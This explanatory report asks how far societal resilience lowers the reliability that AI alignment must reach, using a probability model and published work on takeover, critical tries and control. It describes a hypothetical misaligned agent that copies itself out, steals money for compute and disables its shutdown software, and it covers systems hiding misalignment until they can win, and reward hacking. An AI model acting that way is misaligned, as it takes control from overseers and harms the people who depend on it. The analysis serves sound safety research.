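# Whether societal resilience lowers the reliability that AI alignment must reach

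## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and not seek power against them. Societal resilience is the ability of the world outside the AI system to resist, absorb and recover from harm that AI causes. The question is how reliable alignment has to be if society can survive some of its failures.

Suppose a company deploys an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to run its customers' computer networks. Training has given the agent an objective that nobody at the company intended. After some months, it copies itself onto outside machines, steals money to pay for computing power and disables the software that should have shut it down. Hospitals and banks lose service. Engineers may isolate the copies while the hospitals run on backup systems, and investigators may then work out what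 went wrong in training so that the next agent is better. Alternatively, the agent may evade every attempt to stop it until nobody is able to try again.

Which of these happens depends partly on the agent and partly on the world it acts in. Hardened software leaves it fewer computers to take over. Biosecurity measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early, could keep it from using a biological weapon effectively. Spreading defences over many organisations means that the loss of any one does not decide the outcome. If such measures make recovery likely enough, developers could improve alignment partly by learning from failures, as engineers have done with cars and bridges. But if the measures work only against weak systems, developers will at some point have to get alignment right in a system whose failure they could not survive.

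Iterative correction means improving alignment by observing failures, repairing their causes and trying again. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how a developer could do this for early systems of roughly human-expert ability. The company trains a model, audits it with several largely independent methods, looks for the cause of any warning sign, rewinds the later stages of training and tries again. It continues monitoring the model after release. In partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking (scoring well on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and partly fixed it by adjusting the training. Most of this process happens before the model can hurt anyone outside the company. When failures slip through, societal resilience could allow correction to continue after release, though the failures would still cause damage. Anthropic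 expects the assumptions behind its plan to start failing once systems become substantially superhuman at reasoning. In this report, a superhuman system is one that outperforms the best humans at nearly all strategically important tasks.

### Failures, takeover and critical tries

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that misjudges a share price is therefore incompetent rather than misaligned. It would be misaligned if it pursued something other than its owner's profit. The distinction matters for resilience because a misaligned system may work against the people cleaning up after it, whereas nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith notes, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

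In a partial alignment failure, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and does harm, but humans keep the power to stop and correct it. A fair parallel is an employee who steals until the firm catches and dismisses them. A failure that leaves people unable to intervene is not partial, even if it does hardly any visible damage. A very destructive failure could still be partial. In the argument that Carlsmith examines, AI systems seeking power may do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and permanently disempowering humanity is a further step.

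Takeover is that further step, in which AI systems permanently remove humanity's control over its future, by force or otherwise. It does not require a single victor. Carlsmith observes that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no power compared with humans.

A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to disempower all of humanity if one tried. An AI system could have this ability and never use it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, focuses on this threshold because, once an AI crosses it, human survival depends on what the AI chooses to do. He distinguishes one agent that could take over alone from a group that could do so by coordinating. He also considers the case where agents each seek power for themselves, without a common plan, and their combined effect disempowers humanity over a short or long period.

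A critical try is an occasion on which an alignment failure would be irrecoverable, so nobody could learn from it. The standard example is the first AI system to hold a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a try is critical depends on the stakes, not on how likely failure is. In Carlsmith's example, anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try on whether it contains poison, but nobody worries because it almost never does.

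The answer also depends on what counts as one attempt. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) argues that designers get many attempts at a good athletic shoe, while the founders of a shoe company usually get one attempt at the company. By the same reasoning, a series of small, repairable AI failures does not show that the whole undertaking is repairable.

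### The reliability bar

The reliability bar for a system is the highest probability of alignment failure that people can accept in it, given a limit on the risk of irrecoverable catastrophe. A circus with a net under the trapeze can let a beginner who misses one catch in twenty perform, but without the net it would have to exclude that beginner to stay within the same limit on deaths. The net helps only if the performer lands in it and it holds. A bar of one failure in ten is more lenient than a bar of one in a million. Resilience, where it works, makes the bar more lenient by an amount that depends on the chance of surviving a failure.

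How reliable alignment must be is a separate question from whether developers can make it that reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment, sets a very lenient standard in his list *AGI Ruin*. He would accept a powerful system that performed some pivotal engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doubts that present techniques will achieve even that.

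### Prevention, limitation and recovery

Prevention keeps an alignment failure from happening, through better training, testing before release, or a decision not to build a system. Limitation keeps a system that has already gone wrong from doing much harm, and recovery begins after the harm has occurred.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide the most developed scheme for the later stages. They take as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, and look for ways to intervene later in the chain. Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails tailored to a particular victim. Avoidance would include making a company's staff contact details hard to find. Defence would include training staff to spot such emails and restricting sensitive files to a few people. Remedy would include planting false documents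 among the real ones, so that a thief gains less from what he takes. When the threat is a misaligned system, most avoidance and defence counts as limitation, since the system has already turned against its developers and the measures only confine it. The paper uses "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting in these ways, by identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work.

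Recovery has two parts that are easy to confuse, restoring what was damaged and correcting the cause. A city that has rehearsed restarting its power grid can restart it after an AI system's attack without anyone having learned why the system attacked. Iterative correction requires both parts. An error can also destroy the means of repair. In November 1982, as Yudkowsky recounts, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact. The fault was small, but it was irrecoverable because it cut off the link needed to repair it. An AI system could present the same difficulty by disabling its developers' ability to shut it down or retrain it, and it might do so on purpose.

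### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when a person directs an AI system to do harm, and misalignment is when the system acts against its developers. A fraudster who has an AI write ten thousand phishing emails is misusing it. The system is doing exactly what he asks, so making it more obedient to him would not help.

Much of the writing on resilience is about misuse. Two of the three worked examples in Bernardi and colleagues, election manipulation and cyberterrorism, involve people misusing AI; the third is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the same authors, again uses phishing as an example and takes road traffic as its main precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.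 That is good evidence that societies can adapt to a dangerous technology. But the adaptation took decades, and cars do not try to get around safety measures, as a misaligned AI might.

Of the defenses against human misuse of AI, technical and physical barriers carry over best to misaligned AI. A patched vulnerability is closed to both a criminal gang and a runaway program, and a hospital's backup generator works no matter who or what cut the power. Bernardi and colleagues also propose limiting access to the resources that a harmful act requires, explicitly including access by the AI system itself. Requiring social media accounts to prove they have a human owner might work better against an AI acting alone than against a human manipulator, who can pass the check and then hand the account to an AI.

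Punishment works less well on AI systems than on people. Laws against election interference work because people fear courts and prisons. The threat of shutdown might influence a misaligned system, but it would also give the system a reason to hide. The law can still punish developers, and this may well make them more careful before release, but in that case it works as prevention.

Staged release, which makes a model available to more users in steps, gives society time to prepare before most would-be criminals get access. It offers much less protection against a system that misbehaves inside the company that built it, before any outsider has access.

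Defensive AI is a harder case. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage AI companies to supply it. They reason that widely available systems may lag behind the most capable ones, so defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. This is sensible against a terrorist group with last year's model. But a misaligned system may itself be the most capable one in existence, in which case the attacker has the lead. If the defenders run a copy of it or a closely related system, the defence may go wrong along with the attacker. That would be a correlated failure, in which several systems or defences fail because they share a cause.

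Their example of lost control comes closest to misalignment. Its remedies and defences include human approval for high-stakes decisions, audits, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and powers to remove harmful AI decision-makers. These also apply to misalignment, as long as people notice the problem and the order to remove the system takes effect. The list also includes investment in making AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them. This is alignment research, so it cannot count as part of the resilience that would let society demand less of alignment.

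How well any of these barriers works depends on the attacker. Carlsmith notes in his 2021 report that the success of an attempt to gain power depends on both the system's capability and the strength of the opposition. A defence that stops criminals may therefore be the right kind to use against a misaligned system but too weak to stop it.

### Three claims about resilience

People arguing about resilience tend to conflate three claims, so support for a modest one can be mistaken for support for a bolder one.

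The modest claim is that resilience complements alignment, so that society is safer with both than with alignment alone. Bernardi and colleagues say the same of adaptation and measures that change the AI systems themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda, gives societal resilience its own chapter, alongside chapters on developing trustworthy systems and controlling them. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 also gives resilience a critical role, and calls for stronger infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. One can accept all of this without lowering the reliability required of alignment.

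A bolder claim is that resilience lowers the reliability that alignment needs. Developers could deploy a system with a higher chance of misalignment under the same limit on catastrophic risk, because society would survive more of the failures. This requires defences that work against the system in question, so the claim can hold for one system but not its successor. Bernardi and colleagues come close to this claim for misuse, arguing that a society which has adapted could enjoy more of the benefits of openly released models at less risk, even though open release limits the safeguards a developer can apply. They don't make this argument for misaligned systems, and extending it to them would require separate evidence.

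The boldest claim is that resilience replaces alignment, so that society could deploy AI systems without any assurance about their objectives. This would have to hold for every system that anyone builds, including superhuman ones. Proponents would also have to specify what the defences consist of. Carlsmith, in the 2024 essay, thinks that if development continues unabated, people will probably at some point need other powerful AI agents to constrain a powerful AI agent. The defence would then depend on how those agents behave, and therefore on their alignment.

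### Chronology

The main positions (resilience as the main defence, defensive acceleration, one critical try, and resilience as a help only until AI systems could take over) draw on an exchange that runs through these works:

- 2022: Yudkowsky publishes *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*.
- 2023: Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, publishes his essay on d/acc, or defensive acceleration, a programme of speeding up technologies that protect without concentrating power.
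- May 2024: Bernardi and colleagues publish their paper on societal adaptation.
- June 2024: Carlsmith publishes his essay on first critical tries.
- 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and Buterin writes a response.
- May 2026: Yudkowsky publishes his essay on irretrievability.

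## How the chance of surviving a failure changes the reliability required

Simple arithmetic shows how far resilience can lower the required reliability and where it stops helping. The model here is only an illustration, using round numbers for inputs that nobody has measured for a real AI system.

Let p be the chance that a system suffers an alignment failure, and q the chance that such a failure is irrecoverable. Developers release n systems, and society accepts a total risk R that at least one ends in irrecoverable catastrophe. Better alignment lowers p and better resilience lowers q. In the trapeze example, p is the chance of a missed catch and q is the chance that the net then fails to save the performer.

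One system ends in catastrophe with probability p × q, so humanity gets past it with probability 1 − pq. If the systems fail independently of one another, the chance of getting past all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. It has to be at least 1 − R:

(1 − pq)^n ≥ 1 − R

Solving for p gives the reliability bar:

p ≤ [1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)] / q

When R is small, the right-hand side is close to R/(nq), which is each system's equal share of the accepted risk divided by the chance that a failure is irrecoverable.

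Suppose society accepts a 1% total risk of an irrecoverable failure from 20 systems. If every failure is irrecoverable (q = 1), each system's probability of failure, p, can be about 0.05%. If one failure in ten is irrecoverable, p can be about 0.5%, and if one in a hundred is, p can be about 5%. Resilience that makes failures a hundred times less likely to be irrecoverable therefore allows them to be a hundred times more frequent for the same total risk.

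The more lenient requirement allows harm that the formula leaves out. If p is 5%, twenty systems produce one alignment failure on average, and the formula gives that failure no weight as long as humanity recovers. A failure that closed hospitals for a month, for example, would not count toward R. Society might well want a stricter limit on p to make such failures less likely.

Resilience could replace alignment as a protection against irrecoverable catastrophe only if q fell below about 0.05%, because the formula would then allow p to be 100%.

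### When the last system is harder to survive

A single value of q for all systems is unrealistic, because a defence that contains a weak system may not contain a strong one. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "loss-of-control transition" after which a system achieves its objectives whether or not people share them. He adds that such transitions are not sharp, which suggests that q could rise gradually over several generations of systems.

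When systems differ, each uses up a part of R roughly equal to its own p × q, and these parts must add up to no more than R. Nineteen systems with p = 2% and q = 0.01 use up 0.02% each, or about 0.4% in total. If a twentieth system holds a decisive strategic advantage, so that q = 1, its probability of failure can be at most the remaining risk, about 0.6%.

Better defences against the first nineteen systems would hardly change that figure, since even perfect defences would leave no more than 1% for the twentieth. If a system has q = 1, its permitted probability of failure can never exceed R, however well society is protected against earlier systems. But if defences against the earlier systems were weak enough that q was 0.1 for each, those nineteen would carry a combined risk of 3.7%, and society would exceed its limit before anyone built the twentieth.

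Only making the last system's own failures more survivable would substantially lower the reliability it must reach. Lowering its q from 1 to 0.5 would double its permitted chance of failure, to about 1.2%.

### Learning from failures

With iterative correction, developers also hope to lower p as they learn. Suppose p starts at 20% and developers can halve it after each failure they observe. After five failures p is about 0.6%, but the chance that society survives all five is (1 − q)^5. The table also gives the chance of then surviving one last system with q = 1, both if all the lessons apply to it and if none do.

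| q for the first five failures | Survive all five | Also get past the last system, if the lessons apply | Also get past the last system, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 59.0% | 58.7% | 47.2% |
| 0.01 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 76.1% |

A society that survives only half of its failures is very unlikely to learn this way. A society with q = 0.01 would probably succeed, but its total risk would still be nearly 5%, five times the limit in the earlier example. To keep the total risk from five failures to 1%, q would have to be about 0.002 or lower.

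The process also slows down as p falls, from about one failure in five systems when p is 20% to about one in eighty when p is 1.25%. Developers would need 155 systems on average to see all five failures, and with twenty systems they would typically see about two. They can find failures sooner by provoking them in tests before release, as in Anthropic's plan.

The last column of the table shows the risk when lessons from earlier failures do not carry over to the final system. If developers train that system in a new way, or it can do things its predecessors could not, the earlier repairs may not work on it. If none of them work, its p is 20% again, and with q = 1 it alone carries twenty times the accepted risk. If two of the five halvings still apply, p is 5%. The rate of halving is an assumption, and we would need evidence that institutions learn that reliably from failures.

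### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that systems fail independently. Systems built with similar data and methods may share a flaw, so that all of them fail or none do. If q = 1 and twenty systems share exactly one possible flaw, the highest acceptable p rises from 0.05% to 1%, because there is only one chance of failure instead of twenty. But a shared flaw may also raise q, which would lower the acceptable p. Defences that could handle one rogue system may be overwhelmed by twenty at once, and developers would have no time to learn from the first failure before the other systems failed.

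Defences can also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing and each sufficient on its own. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, such as an extreme or sudden jump in capability. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many, but not all, of these weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns how developers train and design systems, so it bears mainly on p.

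The same arithmetic applies to the defences that determine q. In software security, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a pipeline in which generative models of the same kind write the code, defend it and test it. A flaw in their shared blind spot gets past all three stages. Counting such a pipeline as three independent defences would make q look much smaller than it is.

Uncertainty about q matters even when the defences are probably good. Suppose experts are 90% sure that q is 0.01 for all twenty systems, but see a 10% chance that the defences are useless and q is 1. With R at 1%, the bar is about 0.5%, ten times stricter than the 5% that would apply if they were certain that q is 0.01. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the defences are useless. Evidence that a defence probably works therefore loosens the bar much less than evidence that rules out its complete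 failure.

Such evidence is scarce for threats that have never occurred. The literature review *Extinction of the human species* finds enough data to conclude that threats outside human control are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, but finds far greater uncertainty about human-made threats.

The model treats failures as random accidents, but a misaligned system that understood its position could hide its misalignment, behaving well while it was weak and acting against its developers once it was likely to win. Developers would then underestimate p and have no failures to learn from. Because the system would choose when to act, the failure would come when q was high.

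Concealment also complicates risk assessment in general. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries assume engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption fits AI systems poorly because their reasoning is opaque and they can fail in ways that mask the errors in their output.

Finally, the model lets q fall without any effect on p, although developers who trust society's defences might put less effort into alignment.

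### Layered defence against extinction

The product pq resembles a formula from research on human extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience, in the paper's narrower sense, stops a global catastrophe from ending the species. The paper gives the probability of extinction as c × g × e, where c is the chance that a threat gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

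For a misaligned AI system, c corresponds roughly to p, and g × e to q. The match is imperfect because extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover. The third layer includes people on submarines or in isolated communities, who might survive and rebuild. But if AI systems ran the rest of the world, humanity would have avoided extinction without regaining control over its future. The q for takeover is therefore at least as high as g × e, and could be much higher.

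Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to look for the factor they can halve the most times with the money available, rather than the one they can cut by the most percentage points. Each factor gets more expensive to reduce as the easy measures run out, so a large enough budget should usually be split among all three. This is a good argument for funding resilience alongside alignment.

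Their advice changes when one factor is close to 100% and hard to reduce. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, a global catastrophe is almost certain, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, not on the middle layer. By the same reasoning, if q is near 1 for a superhuman system and nobody knows how to lower it, the money should go to alignment or to preventing anyone from building the system. For weaker systems, the same formula may favour spending on lowering q.

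Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to keep them from interfering with its objectives. They classify this as a "leverage" risk, meaning that the damage grows enormously in a few steps, which leaves few chances to intervene. They also classify it as an "agency" risk, because a deliberate actor may anticipate and counter people's plans for survival.

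They allow that the agent might instead cause a cascade, in which damage grows through many moderate steps, as in an epidemic. People would then have more chances to respond, though they could still fail to stop a cascade that is very fast, goes unnoticed at first or prevents them from cooperating. Plans for responding must also remain usable during the event. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn, for example, against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. Defenders who rely on AI to fight a rogue AI face a similar problem, since they may have to switch off their own tools to contain the rogue AI.

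Like the illustrative model, c × g × e describes one threat at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model interactions between layers, though they give the example of travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but also slow research on a treatment. Their formula shows how to divide effort among defences, but not how much risk to accept.

### Numerical risk thresholds

Regulators in hazardous industries do set values for R, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable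 probability ranges across industries and countries from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. A spread that wide reflects what the activity is worth, what safety costs and how cautious people want to be, as well as calculations of engineering reliability.

A threshold also depends on what it covers. American regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three, which left the total about the same. In the model, the number n accounts for this. A limit of 1% for each of twenty systems would permit a total risk of 18%.

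In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell takes one in ten million per year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction would be far worse, so he puts its acceptable chance between one in 100 million and one in a billion. R = 1% is extremely permissive compared with these thresholds. If R were one in 100 million for the twenty systems, each could have at most about a one in 20 million chance of failing, even with q at 0.01.

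The odds that researchers give for an AI catastrophe are far above such limits. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports figures of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. These are personal estimates, and they do not all refer to the same outcome or period. If the risk were 10%, resilience that cut it a hundredfold would still leave a risk of 0.1%, which is 100,000 times the looser of Russell's limits.

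Russell also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Separate limits would fix one defect of the model, because a failure that closed hospitals would count against its own limit even if humanity recovered from it.

Setting a required reliability is easier than showing that a system meets it. Suppose twenty systems in a row show no alignment failure. If each had a 10% chance of failure, this would still happen about one time in eight. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.05%, developers would need about 6,000 independent systems without a failure, and even that would be weak evidence if the systems could hide their misalignment. Koessler and colleagues add that there is little data on past incidents, that people understand poorly why AI systems fail, and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They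 recommend that, until the estimates improve, numerical thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk.

AI companies rely mostly on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a system must have additional safeguards. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that these thresholds often neglect conditions outside the AI system. Those conditions largely determine q. A company that looks only at capability cannot relax its standard when hospitals improve their backup systems, or tighten it when those backups deteriorate.

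Ziosi and colleagues also criticise companies for judging a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline rises with every release, each increase can look small while the total risk grows unnoticed, because companies check only the latest pq and don't compare the sum with R.

### Which quantity each dispute concerns

People who disagree about resilience are often making different assumptions about these quantities.

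| Position or dispute | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| Resilience as the main defence | Whether q can stay low enough for the systems that people actually build |
| Defensive acceleration | Whether better defences can keep q well below 1 even for a superhuman system |
| One critical try | How high p is for the first system with q near 1, and whether earlier lessons lower it |
| Resilience as a help until AI systems could take over | How q rises with capability, and when it comes close to 1 |
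| Biological defence | How much q falls if an AI system cannot use a pathogen effectively |
| Hardened software | How much q falls if a system can seize fewer computers |
| Rivals and institutions | Whether others can keep q below 1 for the leading system, or would fail along with it |
| Learning from failures | How much each observed failure lowers p, and for which later systems |
| Accumulating failures | Whether a large n, or damage left by earlier failures, makes the total risk too high |
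| Safety standards | Who sets R, and whether developers let p rise when q falls |

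## The view that resilience should be the main defence against AI risk

Some researchers expect q, the chance that an alignment failure is irrecoverable, to stay low for any AI system that people can usefully plan for now. They doubt that AI will suddenly gain overwhelming power, so they would put most of the effort into making society more resilient. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet, but call it "normal" because they regard it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

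Proponents of this view argue that the main defence against misalignment lies "downstream" of the AI model, in the systems and institutions it acts on. They already want better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure to protect against criminals, and these measures would also limit what an AI system could do if it acted against its developers.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, roughly how well it performs tasks, from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. An AI that could manage an electricity grid better than the grid's engineers has no power over the grid until somebody connects the AI to it or the AI breaks in.

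Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as a two-step process: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. But people could still keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power, or align powerful systems so that they don't use it against humans. Those who worry about superintelligence mostly despair of restricting power and concentrate on alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view and concentrate on restricting power.

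Many of the proposed methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege" in computer security, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a preset limit. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones. A company would apply most of these methods to its own system, so they fall between alignment and societal resilience. They limit the harm a misaligned system can do but don't make it better aligned.

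Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a very capable AI system should be compared with people working with AI, because people become more capable by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people working with it. Computers beat people at chess because they calculate fast, but few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. Where one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for containment, because a system that could persuade an engineer to give it access could use that access to gain power.

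Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to weed out dangerous systems before trusting them. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it make consequential decisions. This works against a clumsy system but not against one that behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look for it by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI, with outside defences to fall back on. They concede that the value of inspection depends on the system's design and how much developers invest in understanding it.

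### The slow spread of technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society will have time to adapt, because researchers must invent a method, companies must turn it into products, and people and organisations must then change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

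AI has spread slowly where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, made by Epic, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

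If AI spreads this way, people will discover many alignment failures while the systems have little responsibility, and institutions will have years to respond. Developers could then learn from failures at a low q, which is the favourable case for iterative correction.

### Policies that help whichever view is right

Narayanan and Kapoor would not use numerical risk estimates to decide how reliable alignment must be. They argue that such estimates have no sound basis for AI, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their view is wrong. Early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government would all qualify.

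Some of their other proposals are riskier. They favour open release of models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators instead of one, because depending on a few companies or one regulator creates single points of failure. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

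People can support resilience without thinking that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be right, because defenders must not slow down while adversaries speed up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* examines AI both as a technology spreading through fallible institutions and as a path to systems that people may be unable to control. The stronger recommendation, that resilience should be the *main* defence, does depend on the premise that AI is normal.

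### How society would adapt

Bernardi and colleagues describe in more detail what the work would involve, though they present adaptation as a complement to safer AI systems. One reason they give for adaptation is that powerful AI is getting cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers will be able to build powerful systems, and some will leave out safeguards or let their models be stolen. Outside defences apply to those developers' systems too, even though a leading company's alignment work does not lower p for them.

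"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Changing an AI system or restricting access to it affects the first two stages. Adaptation addresses the other three through avoidance of harmful use, defence against the initial harm and remedy of the wider impact.

In their example of losing control to AI decision-makers, nobody has to intend harm. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better than people. As the work becomes harder for people to check, they hand over the checking too. The initial harm comes when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and nobody can oversee them effectively. Even if its decisions are better than people's on average, some may be much worse, such as a decision to escalate a military conflict. If the systems are also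 misaligned, humanity could lose control permanently.

To avoid harmful AI decisions, regulators could keep AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. As a defence, lawmakers could require human oversight of particular decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill proposed for nuclear launches. Auditors could check AI decisions before anyone acted on them, and testers could try to fool the auditors. As a remedy, an agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from a company, much as antitrust agencies intervene when corporate decisions hurt consumers. Institutions could also share incident reports to find patterns of failure too scattered for any one of them to notice.

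Society would choose among such measures by repeatedly assessing risks, evaluating responses, adopting the best ones and measuring the results. A banking regulator, for example, might count the banks that let AI approve loans without review, compare several limits, impose one and check whether bad decisions became rarer. Reports of large training runs and tests before release would give the regulator early warning, while usage statistics and incident reports would show what happened afterwards.

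The cycle works only while people can still put their chosen response in place. An agency can remove an AI executive if the company's staff and the courts obey its order, but perhaps not if they all depend on AI systems that resist the order. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could become irreversible if left unchecked even temporarily. They also note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects.

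Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the value of human approval as one of the defences. They expect that if a person must approve every action, either the reviewer will start approving actions without properly checking them or the product will lose out to a less safe one. They would rather have people audit and monitor AI systems and intervene when necessary.

### What this implies for the reliability bar

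On this view, alignment is one safeguard among many. Airlines can use engines that occasionally fail because a twin-engine aircraft can land on one. Narayanan and Kapoor value alignment training for reducing harmful outputs and discouraging casual misuse, but would not rely on it to prevent a catastrophe. In their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, society could accept a p of several per cent in many systems, because restricted access and outside defences would keep q very small.

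The bar would then depend on both the model and how people use it. A 5% chance of misalignment might be acceptable in a system that drafts letters but not in the same system running a power station. If a company later gave its letter-writing system access to bank accounts, q would rise and the bar would have to be stricter, even though the model had not changed. A lenient alignment standard therefore requires strict limits on what the system can access, and somebody to enforce them.

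### The objection that the argument assumes superhuman systems away

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) responds to this view. It agrees that controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better solutions, but it doesn't expect AI to stay at that level. It compares a superintelligent adversary to Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but it won't stop Mossad. Spy agencies therefore secure their computers and also try to make sure that their own employees aren't working for the enemy. Alignment is the equivalent for AI. Against a system this capable, q could be close to 1, and the lenient bar would no longer apply.

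They also see no reason why human performance should be the limit. Forecasting improved when researchers identified unusually skilled forecasters, and again when they found better ways to combine forecasts. Any limit declared before these advances would have been wrong, which is a fair reason not to declare one too soon. But it does not establish that AI will outperform people who have AI tools of their own.

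Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They therefore do not think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, would produce superintelligence. This reply is convincing for a system that acts only with permission, since being cleverer does not automatically give it access to a bank. But a cleverer system may be better at stealing passwords or deceiving staff, so whether the outside limits hold would depend on its capability. To maintain those limits, defenders would need AI tools that were good enough and did not work against them. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

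Narayanan and Kapoor decline to look beyond the advanced but not superintelligent AI they describe, saying that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have tried to predict electricity. So neither their argument nor the policies they recommend specify how reliable alignment must be before a developer builds a system that could disempower humanity. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project objects that this treats great uncertainty as safety, as many people did with COVID-19 in early 2020. The objection is partly unfair, since many of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help even if their view is wrong.

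### Adoption and autonomous AI in 2026

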